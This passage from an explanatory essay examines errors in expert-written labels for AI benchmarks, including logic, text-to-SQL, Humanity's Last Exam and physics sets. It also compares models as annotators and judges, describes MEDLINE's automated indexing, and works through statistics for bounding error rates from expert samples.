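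The same numbers can test the premise itself. When the 98% accurate model agrees with a label, it is right 99.8% of the time. When it disagrees, it is right 81% of the time. Agreement is therefore better evidence of truth than disagreement, as the premise requires, but most of the disagreements are the labellers' mistakes. A model that is only 60% accurate is right in just 11.5% of its disagreements with the same labels. In general, a disagreement is more likely to be the model's fault than the labeller's only if the model errs more often than the labeller:

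(1 − a)(1 − e) > ae, which simplifies to 1 − a > e

Gold-standard labels can be good enough to show that a weak model performs poorly but useless for finding a strong model's mistakes.

### Logic and database queries

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) re-annotated parts of two collections that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language that software can reason with. One sentence in MALLS reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its formula reversed this, stating that every relaxing vacation includes both. Software using that formula could not conclude that a vacation with both is relaxing.

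Two reviewers with training in logic each checked half of the items, then checked each other's half and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS items. In FOLIO, 29 of the faulty formulas broke the rules of the notation, for example with mismatched brackets. The other 88 were well formed but had the wrong meaning. FOLIO also has simpler labels that mark each conclusion as true, false or uncertain. Of those 202 labels, 17 (8.4%) were wrong, which is close to the rate in the worked example above.

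The 42.5% error rate for FOLIO is per item, and 73 of the 275 items are whole stories of about six sentences, which count as wrong if any sentence is wrong. If each faulty story has only one bad sentence, the error rate per sentence is closer to 18%. In MALLS, GPT-4 wrote the formulas and people then checked the test set, so its error rate is more a measure of the checking than of expert writing.

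With the corrected formulas, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO. GPT-4o-mini rose from 48.4% to 61.5% and Qwen3-30B from 47.5% to 58.5%. The models' ranking stayed the same, but Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7. Some of the gain may come from tidier inputs, because the models also received a corrected list of the permitted predicates.

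Rankings changed much more in text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a database query in SQL. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two widely used benchmarks. An AI agent ran trial queries on each database and reported suspected errors, and two researchers independently checked every report. The team then searched for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases and added those from an earlier audit. In total, the team found errors in 263 of 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%).

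Some errors were slips, such as giving a map function latitude and longitude in the wrong order. Others came from not knowing the subject. One annotator treated "grades 1 through 12" as the same as "K-12", which includes kindergarten. Another assumed that Formula 1 drivers with the status "+1 Lap" had not finished the race, although they had finished, one lap behind the winner. More than half of the faulty items in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the database. Ambiguity affected about 30% of the faulty items in BIRD and 24% in Spider.

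To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and reran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Systems moved five places on average. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones.

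The 16 systems' ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, so the choice of questions does not explain most of the change in ranking. Systems with similar scores can still easily swap places in a sample of only 100 questions.

The audit also found that a model had been rewarded for making the same mistakes as the annotators. The score of SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 56% to 52%. It lost its mark on three questions after only the reference query was corrected. On two of these, both the model and the annotators had wrongly counted duplicates.

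### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models could already answer. This kept the exam hard, but it also tends to concentrate wrong answer keys. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 80 of which have a wrong key, and models can answer 60% of the other 920. The filter removes 552 sound questions and leaves 368. A model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all of the 80 faulty questions survive, and their share rises from 8% of the submissions to about 18% of the exam. Filtering with stronger models would raise it further.

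Human review did not make up for this. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy.

That headline figure comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. In *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) describes how an agent and independent specialists examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%. A paper that contradicts an answer does not always prove it wrong, so the 30% and 18% figures may not measure the same thing.

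Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it repeatedly, and the team's own experts then decided whether it could stay as it was. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For those that could be repaired, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" group. Some revisions only affected the explanation of an answer, and a question in the uncertain group may be sound, so these figures don't show that 73% of the exam was faulty.

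Some of the faults in chemistry and biology were basic. One question gave molecular masses that no combination of its protein and lipid could match. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed or passed only after changes, 38.2% had a wrong answer.

After the revision, seven models' scores rose by 8 to 12 points and their order did not change. On the questions whose wording or answer needed correcting, scores rose by 30 to 40 points and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Using models to spot suspect answers could have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to produce, although experts made the final decisions.

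The physics questions show how misleading a strong model's apparent errors can be. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on four benchmarks, including the exam's physics questions. Physics doctoral students then looked at the questions on which graders had rejected all of the model's answers.

| Benchmark | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
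| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Grading software can reject an answer that matches the key, which is not the expert's mistake. On PHYBench, for example, it gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. But in the exam's physics questions, 88% of the rejections came from faults in the question or its key. Without those questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

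The reviewers checked only the answers that had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer key that the model happened to match, and their corrections were almost certain to raise its score. This selection can't explain all of the faults, though. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a collection on condensed matter, reviewers checked every question in their sample regardless of the model's answer, and found faults in 21 of 56 questions on CritPt and 30 of 50 on CMT-Benchmark.

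After the corrections, the order of three leading commercial models changed on PHYBench and UGPhysics, and GPT-5.6 Sol moved into first place on both. This is weak evidence that the old rankings were wrong, because GPT-5.6 Sol's failures determined which questions the reviewers saw. Faulty questions on which only its rivals had lost a mark stayed in the benchmarks. The three models kept their order on the other four benchmarks, but on CMT-Benchmark the open model Kimi K3, which had been half a point ahead of all three, fell to third place.

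### Models that know more than their labellers

If a model errs less often than the experts who wrote its test labels, most of its apparent errors will actually be errors in the labels. This has already happened in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from physicists who had worked out the answers. A leading expert could typically solve one of these problems in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without human help.

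Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers marked several of its answers wrong when they differed from the contributors' solutions. When the researchers went back to the contributors, the original solutions turned out to contain subtle errors, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. The one problem Astra failed required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

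The contributors rechecked their answers because the model had disagreed with them, so a mistake that the contributors and the model shared could have gone unnoticed. But nearly all of the answers were hard-to-guess numbers, so a corrected calculation would be unlikely to match the model's value by chance. In two other problems, the wording did not specify a convention, and the researchers accepted the ones that the models had used.

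If Chandra and colleagues had treated the contributors' solutions as final, they would have marked down the best model for correct answers. Training on such solutions would be worse, because the model would learn the experts' errors.

It is less clear what this means for maintenance records. A physics problem usually contains what is needed to solve it, and anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. But no calculation can show whether the bearing at the rice mill wore out or seized. A better model may detect that a note contradicts an earlier work order, but it cannot recover a cause that nobody wrote down, so someone may have to inspect the part. Models are most likely to outperform expert labellers where the correct answer follows from the text, a calculation or data the model can query.

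### Double labelling

One way to catch experts' errors is to have two experts label each item separately and a third settle their disagreements. If the first two err independently, each on 8% of yes-or-no items, they will disagree on 14.7% of items (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). Both will be wrong on only 0.64% (0.08 × 0.08), but those errors will go unnoticed because the two labels match.

BIRD was built in a very similar way. Two annotators worked on each item independently, and an expert then reviewed the result. Jin and Zhu still found errors in more than half of the items they checked. For Spider 2.0, a first round of validation corrected 45% of the items and a second corrected 5%. The audit still found errors in 62.8% of the items with public answers, although the drop between rounds may have suggested that few remained.

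Double labelling can fail when annotators share a misunderstanding. One BIRD database lists schools and school districts together, and a column called "rtype" distinguishes them. The database's description listed that column as "unuseful". Any annotator who believed the description would count districts as schools, and a second annotator who relied on the same description would agree.

Auditors disagree with one another too. Two of Ansari and colleagues' reviewers examined 196 of the rejected answers and gave the same diagnosis for 71%. Most of their disagreements were about whether the question or the grading was at fault, but in 22 cases (11%) they disagreed about whether the model had been wrong at all. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas and 7% of those in MALLS. A third opinion or a discussion can settle such cases but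 does not guarantee the right answer, so a corrected gold standard still has an error rate.

### Recording disagreement

A project can keep the spread of labels instead of forcing a verdict, as Yang Liu proposed in 2023. This suits cases like the speculative decoding question, where a single label would hide a reasonable difference of opinion. Zhai and colleagues' uncertain group serves a similar purpose, and it includes notes on why each item is in doubt and what kind of specialist might resolve it. Brunello and colleagues flagged ambiguous sentences, such as "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds", which may or may not allow a pet to be both. On the corrected FOLIO items, Gemma scored 74.2% overall and 82.7% on the unambiguous ones, so some of its remaining errors may have been acceptable readings.

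The spread of annotators' labels can't reveal a mistake that they all make. If six annotators all trust a misleading description of the "rtype" column, they will agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement will make it look certain.

A model can agree with an expert more often than another expert does without having copied anyone's mistakes. If two experts each err independently on 8% of yes-or-no items, they agree with each other on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85.3%, of the items. A perfect model agrees with either expert on 92%. A score well above 92% would raise the suspicion that the model had copied the expert's mistakes.

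In Ming Liu's *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), two fourth-year clinical students sorted a language model's wrong answers to medical questions into three types. They agreed 94% of the time on whether an error was "overthinking", meaning that the model usually got the question right but failed in some long attempts. Identifying this type takes little medical judgement because it depends mainly on counting right and wrong attempts. Across all three types, the students' kappa was 0.61, close to that of the annotators of materials science texts. They disagreed mostly on whether the model had lacked a fact or had reasoned badly from correct facts. Because the students were classifying errors, these figures are only a rough guide to how often physicians would agree on whether a medical answer is right.

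### Using models to find suspect labels

Models can also help experts find the labels most worth rechecking. Jin and Zhu's agent used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. The researchers agreed with 83% of its error reports on BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. The agent also caught 85.7% of the 161 faulty items that human specialists had found in an earlier audit of BIRD.

Brunello and colleagues used Gemma to check each formula and propose a replacement for any it flagged as doubtful. They simulated a reviewer who starts with the flagged formulas and never makes a mistake. To make 90% of the FOLIO items correct, this reviewer had to check about 20% of them, compared with 76% when checking the original collection in random order. For MALLS, 5% was enough, because Gemma's replacements had already fixed most of the errors. On a third collection, whose formulas were all correct to begin with,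 the process introduced errors into at most 5% of them.

Gemma approved about half of the formulas, and more than 97% of those were right. The few errors among them would be hard to find, because a reviewer who checks formulas in the order the model suggests reaches them last. A model fine-tuned on a project's own labels is a poor choice for checking those labels, since it may have learned the mistakes it is supposed to catch and would then approve them.

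This kind of rechecking is also open to automation bias. The students who reviewed the four physics benchmarks could see an AI-written preliminary review. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution.

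## What can replace expert labels

The third premise is that nothing cheaper can replace expert labels. Expert labels contain many mistakes, so a substitute need not be perfect, but it has to come close to their quality at a lower cost. That cost should include the work people still do, such as defining the categories and writing the test labels.

### Labels written by models

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared how well ChatGPT and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and its labels cost about a thirtieth as much.

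Accuracy here meant agreement with political science students whom the researchers had trained, on texts where two students had chosen the same label. The students were therefore right by definition, and ChatGPT could not have outscored them. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label at least 91% of the time, while two students did so 79% of the time. This greater consistency doesn't show that ChatGPT's labels were correct, because it could make the same mistake in both runs.

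By 2025, researchers were testing models on labelling work done by experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* took 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, and gave six models the same written guidelines that the experts had used. Of the four models without built-in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average accuracy, at 68.7%. It scored 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47.0% on the other, so accuracy on one legal task was a poor guide to accuracy on another. Asking these four models to reason step by step slightly lowered the average accuracy of each.

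These scores also measure agreement with the experts' labels. The experts had reached a consensus on each label, so another expert working alone would probably have scored below 100% too. The study didn't measure how far below, so it's hard to know how much of the gap was due to model error. The models are also nearly two years old.

Labels made by a model can replace expert labels in training, even if people still write the test labels. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for the World Bank that finds references to datasets in reports on refugees and conflict. A small model proposed possible references, and GPT-4o kept, corrected or rejected each one under written rules. For example, it kept a food-security survey but rejected the "Annual Mindanao Displacement Dashboard", which is a publication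 about data, not a dataset. The team then fine-tuned the small model on the results and on invented examples of difficult cases.

On 1,706 passages with human-approved labels, the tool had a precision of 74.1% and a recall of 70.5%. It did much worse on project documents, where 11 of the 16 references it reported were false. The team did not train a second version on hand-written labels, so the results don't show how much accuracy was lost by using cheaper labels. People seem to have made at least some of the test labels by judging candidates proposed by models, so the true recall may be lower.

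### Models as judges

A model can also grade other models' output. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 questions in their field, the experts chose the better of two OpenAI models' answers, and GPT-4 did the same.

GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field.

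The judges' reasons are more worrying than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to favour detailed answers, while the experts preferred short ones that a patient could follow.

Szymanski and colleagues suspected that models learn lay people's preferences, because lay people provide most of the feedback used in training. In a follow-up, GPT-4 agreed with members of the public more when it was not acting as an expert. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a broader 2025 test of 11 models on 20 tasks, in which the models' labels also correlated more with non-experts' labels than with experts'.

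A developer who wants to use a model judge has to check it against experts first. *Thomson* (2026), which describes training a model with help from specialists, warns that this check is unreliable if the experts' labels are inconsistent.

### Comparisons with 2026 models

Newer models are much better than GPT-4 at extracting facts from technical papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested whether seven models could rebuild an expert's table of how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. The measurements came from 18 articles, some from the 1980s. With a detailed prompt written by an expert, GPT-5.5 filled in 95.7% of the entries correctly. The models rarely got the binding strength wrong, but they correctly identified the form of the protein used in the experiment only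 80.7% of the time.

Romanov and colleagues also found several errors in the expert's table, including a wrong conversion factor, and corrected them before scoring. They noticed the errors because nearly all the models' answers differed from the table, so the corrections probably raised the scores, though they also made them fairer.

The prompts contained much of the expertise. All the models did worse when they wrote their own prompts from a short brief. GPT-5.5 fell from 95.6% to 90.3% on a subset of eight articles. The largest average drop, 27.5 points, was in identifying how the experimenters had made the measurement. When the models also had to find the articles, the best model found only 53.7% of the expert's sources on average. Models could therefore do most of the reading and copying, but they still needed an expert to define what to look for and choose the sources.

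In a second test, two reviewers with doctoral-level scientific training checked ten papers on brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain-like tissue, against 23 reporting criteria. They agreed with each other on 79.1% of the yes-or-no decisions. The models agreed with the reviewers about as often, on 81.1%.

Models have also come close to people in other recent results, but the comparisons need care. In *ReviewMap* (2026), five people with training in machine learning labelled 470 comments from peer reviews, with an average kappa of 0.555 between pairs. A panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.686 against the five people's combined labels. This comparison favours the panel, because combining labels removes some of each person's mistakes. A fairer test would also compare each person with the combined labels of the other four. The panel also overused one category,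 applying it to 75 comments when the people applied it to 51.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from experts at appraising 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three experts answered the specialist questions about each paper, and the researchers tested whether adding a model's answers lowered the group's agreement. On multiple-choice questions, the experts' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.34. Adding a fourth opinion to a group that already disagrees may not lower its agreement much, so the test was easier to pass than "indistinguishable from experts" suggests. Two Gemini models were too lenient and often accepted that a paper met a criterion for causation when the experts did not.

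*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had worse results with even newer models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 90 items from astronomy abstracts, which included deciding whether a question had been "substantially resolved". Each model's kappa with a professional annotation team was 0.21, slightly below that of the much older GPT-4.1. But the team and a non-expert reader agreed no better with each other, which suggests that the instructions left the categories too vague. Neither a stronger model nor a second expert can fix that without clearer instructions.

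### Several models are not several experts

In the astronomy test, the two newest models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, about three times their agreement with the annotation team. In *ReviewMap*, a panel of openly available models had a kappa of 0.836 with the commercial panel, well above either panel's agreement with people. Models from different companies seem to share labelling tendencies that people don't have.

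The value of a vote among models depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of items (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they all get the same items wrong, the vote is always unanimous and the majority is wrong on 10%.

Asking one model to play several experts helps even less. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found that two runs of the same model with different expert personas agreed with each other more than two different models with the same persona did. The paper also tested models on 336 statements on which human experts had first disagreed and then reached a consensus. The models were given the experts' original labels and asked to simulate the discussion, but they reached the experts' consensus only about half the time. Adding profiles of the actual experts didn't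 improve this.

Votes among different models can still be useful. In the organoid test, a majority of five different models matched the reviewers' shared verdicts 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of one model. A model's answers were also less reliable when its runs disagreed. The majority answer matched the reviewers' shared verdict in only 55.2% of cases when the five runs split three to two, compared with 93.2% when all five agreed. A project could send the split cases to experts and save much of their time, although it would still miss the mistakes that every model makes.

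### Records left by institutions

Organisations' records of past decisions can serve as labels, so nobody has to write new ones. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used records of where research had been published. They sorted management journals into four tiers of prestige and reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing. They then fine-tuned models on 4,479 pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier.

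The test set had 120 newer pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading models without this training | 31.1% |

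The expert majority figure covers only 89 pitches, because the votes on the other 31 were tied. Each pitch averaged about three expert votes, so a larger panel might have done better. But the fine-tuned model's lead is large, and newer general models did not close the gap (GPT-5.5 scored 27.1%).

In this test, the correct answer is the tier of the journal that published the article. The tier probably reflects quality to some extent, but it also depends on fashion, the authors' reputation and their choice of journal. Every article had been published, so the test can't show whether a model could tell publishable work from unpublishable work, or whether the findings held up. Editors had also seen the methods and results, which the pitches left out. The model was therefore better than the experts at predicting journals' decisions from a summary, but it may not be better at judging research. Gong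 and colleagues call the tiers a proxy, not a measure of merit.

The model may have relied partly on shortcuts, such as which topics each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues argue against this because models without the training scored close to chance. But those models had no examples showing which topics went with which tier, so their low scores don't rule out shortcuts. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on management scored 55.0% in that field but averaged 37.9% in seven other social sciences. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to management.

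These records are cheap because experts have already done the work, with editors and reviewers making the original decisions and specialists on the research team sorting the journals into tiers. Pooling many decisions may make the records useful, since the 48 experts agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.047).

Records also go out of date. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same type of model trained on recent ones. The older model put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, because journals had become more selective.

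A plant has similar records, such as work-order types and withdrawals from the parts store. They can be misleading because people keep them for other purposes. A model trained on the mistaken "Preventive" labels in Raj's work orders, for example, would learn to repeat the mistake. Parts-store records could show that someone withdrew a bearing, but not whether the old one had worn out.

### What a logical check can prove

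Gong and colleagues point out that AI has advanced fastest where something can check the output, as with mathematical proofs and computer code. A reasoner can check parts of an ontology too. It is a program that works out what follows from a set of formal statements and whether they contradict one another.

*Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (Goyal, Kamath and Sunder, 2026) describes work at the engineering company Siemens, where experts assess the risks of AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no items and 63 rules. One rule flags a risk of hallucination, meaning false output, for any system that contains an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, translate such rules into OWL, a standard language for ontologies. Every rule it wrote needed at least one correction.

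They found five types of error, and four of them were invisible in the written file:

| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The same name stood for both a category and a single thing | The reasoner reported a contradiction |
| The file gave the wrong address for another ontology | An editing program failed to load that ontology |
| A chatbot became a kind of hazard | The reasoner's conclusions about a test case were absurd |
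| An output had the general type "modality" when the rule needed "text" | The rule did not flag the hazard |
| Rules and project data were in one file | The database could not reason over them properly |

The second error was partly visible in the text. Of the other four, only the first was a contradiction that the reasoner could report without further help. The reasoner accepted a chatbot as a hazard because the ontology had no statement that an AI system cannot be one. Adding that statement would have made the reasoner report a contradiction. Because it was missing, the researchers needed a test case for which an expert already knew the right conclusion. The fourth error produced no warning because OWL treats missing information as unknown rather than false.

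A reasoner can check whether a set of statements is consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. It can also prove that a new statement follows from the set by showing that its opposite would contradict the set. In the rice mill's database, "the bearing wore out" and "the bearing seized for lack of grease" are each consistent with the ontology and the original note, but neither follows from them. If the ontology allows only one failure mode per order and a model records both, the reasoner can report the conflict but can't determine which statement to remove.

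With the corrected rules, the reasoner took under a second to list the hazards for a project. Its conclusions about two projects, one of them invented, matched the experts' assessment for 15 representative rules. Experts had also checked how the questionnaire's items corresponded to terms in the ontology. With the reasoner, people didn't have to compare every answer with every rule, but they still had to decide what the rules meant and what the right conclusions would be.

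### Indexing the medical literature

The US National Library of Medicine has already replaced most of its routine expert labelling. Its MEDLINE database describes more than 32 million articles, mostly in biomedicine, with terms from a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings. An article about heart attacks gets the term "myocardial infarction", so people can find it whichever name its authors used.

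For decades, trained indexers read the articles and chose the terms. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025) describes how a program gradually took over this work. In 2002 the program began suggesting terms, which indexers could accept or ignore. In 2011 it began indexing articles from 14 journals by itself, with people reviewing the results. In April 2022 the library extended full automation to all MEDLINE journals. Indexing an article had often taken a month or more, and now it can take less than a day.

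The first programs relied mainly on keywords, similar articles and rules that people had refined over many years. In 2024 the National Library of Medicine replaced them with a neural network, MTIX, which it trained on millions of records from 2007 to 2022. The library's *MTIX* (2024) reports an F1 of 74% for the new model and 58% for its predecessor, with most of the gain in recall. The gold standard was human indexing, so the score measures how well the model reproduces the indexers' choices, including their mistakes.

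MTIX's training records also included terms that an older program had suggested and a person had accepted. Wilson cites a study in which indexers' use of that program's suggestions rose from about 16% in 2002 to 62% in 2014.

Wilson tested the automatic records with *Malus*, the term for apple trees and their fruit. Of 1,705 records with this term that no person had reviewed, 135 (7.9%) were not about apples. In 80 of these, the word "apple" was part of a figure of speech, such as "bad apples". Another 50 contained a name, such as Apple Inc. or the Miyake-Apple technique, a way of analysing cataract surgery.

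MTIX had indexed only 82 of the records, all correctly. The error rate for articles published from 2022 to 2024 was about 5%. At that rate, the chance of 82 correct records would have been less than 2%, so the improvement is probably real. But the search covered only one term, chosen because it has many other meanings, and could find only records that already had it. It would have missed any article about apple orchards that MTIX had failed to label. MTIX also uses only titles and abstracts, whereas the indexers could read the whole article.

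Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, reviewed 64 publications on the system and concluded that MTIX was not yet fully equivalent to human indexing and that about a third of records still needed human curation. The library chooses which records to review by their importance to users, giving priority to clinical trials, systematic reviews and articles about genes or proteins, so the share reviewed is not an error rate. Many of the reviewed records may need no changes, and some of the others may be wrong.

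MEDLINE is strong evidence that a large collection can manage without an expert labelling every item. It is weaker evidence that expert labels are unnecessary, because the library could replace expert labelling only after spending decades building up labelled records. A plant with a few hundred labelled work orders does not have a comparable collection.

### Labels for new concepts

A model can't learn about a concept from records written before the concept existed. If the library adds a heading for a newly discovered disease, none of the records from 2007 to 2022 will have it. A model like MTIX, which learns how words in an abstract relate to past headings, can't learn to assign the new heading until someone applies it to some articles.

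Curators could provide those first labels, since they still review about a third of the automated records. But they choose which records to review by their importance to users, so a new concept in a less popular field may get few labels. A curator who starts from the model's suggestions also has to notice that a term is missing. Users can report mistakes, and the library says it uses these reports to improve the model, but a user who searches for the new term will not see the articles that lack it.

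The library could also retrain the model on its recent records. But no person has checked the terms in about two thirds of the automated ones, so on those the model would be learning from its own output. If it had never used the new heading, those records would train it to keep omitting the heading. Since 2018, the library has marked each record to show whether a program indexed it and whether a person then reviewed it, so it can limit training to records that people have checked. There will be fewer of these each year than when indexers handled everything.

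A general language model may need fewer examples because it can read a definition of the new term. But definitions alone are not always enough, as Jev's weak results with the catalogue of attack techniques showed. Invented examples, like those in the World Bank project, can fill some gaps, but someone who knows the concept well has to check them. If the rice mill installs a new kind of sorting machine, its old work orders won't show how to classify the machine's faults, so an engineer will have to classify the first ones.

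## Estimating the error rate from a sample of expert labels

A plant with a few hundred labelled work orders cannot train a system like MTIX, but it may have enough labels to estimate how often a model is wrong. The fourth premise is that labels let people find errors and put a bound on how many remain. Setting that bound requires only a random sample of the output and ordinary statistics.

### Samples without errors

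Suppose engineers draw n triples at random from a large database, check them and find no mistakes. Some of the unchecked triples may still be wrong. If a share p of all the triples is wrong, each draw has a chance of 1 − p of being right, and the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

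Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because a run of operations without a complication does not mean the complication never happens.

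| Triples checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong triples this allows in a database of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The bound depends on how many triples the engineers check and hardly at all on the size of the database. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, that supports "under 1%" whether the database holds 10,000 triples or 10 million. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no errors, because smaller samples often can't distinguish between low rates. A sample of 300 would contain no errors 97% of the time if 1 triple in 10,000 were wrong, and 74% of the time if 1 in 1,000 were.

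A single mistake among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Correcting that triple does not lower the bound, because the unchecked triples are as likely to be wrong as before. When a sample has more than a few mistakes, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the share of mistakes in the sample. In the wind turbine project, assessors approved 77.5% of the failure modes in 800 records. If those records were a random sample, the margin is about 2.9 percentage points.

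### Correcting a model judge

Experts can check only a small part of a large database, but a model judge can check all of it. The judge's verdicts are cheap and probably biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources by using the expert sample to measure the judge's bias and then subtracting it:

estimate = judge's average on all items − judge's average error on the expert sample

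Suppose a judge passes 94% of 10,000 triples. Experts check a random 400 of them, and the two sets of verdicts compare as follows:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 344 | 28 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 20 |

On these 400 triples, the judge passes 372 (93%) and the experts pass 352 (88%). The judge's pass rate is therefore 5 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 94% − 5%, or 89%.

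The margin has two parts, one for the judge's errors on the n expert-checked triples and one for its verdicts on all N triples:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N)

Each triple in the sample has an error of +1 if the judge wrongly passes it (7% of the sample), −1 if the judge wrongly fails it (2%) and 0 otherwise. The variance of the errors is 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05², or 0.0875, and the variance of the verdicts is 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.0564. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0875/400 + 0.0564/10,000), or about 2.9 points. The formula treats the 400 and the 10,000 as separate sets, but the overlap makes little difference here.

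The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 88% with a margin of 3.2 points. Experts working alone would need about 470 labels to reach a margin of 2.9 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts have saved only about 70 expert labels.

The gain is small because the judge is only slightly more accurate than one that passes every triple. It agrees with the experts on 91% of the sample, while a judge that passed everything would agree on 88%. Using such a judge would leave the estimate at 88% and the margin at 3.2 points, the same as with expert labels alone. The gain grows when the judge's errors are rare compared with the mistakes it is meant to detect. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of the triples and wrongly failed 1%, the margin would fall to about 1.8 points, which would take about 1,250 expert labels to match without a judge. A judge that errs very often can make the margin wider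 than it would be with expert labels alone, and *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adapting to the quality of the predictions.

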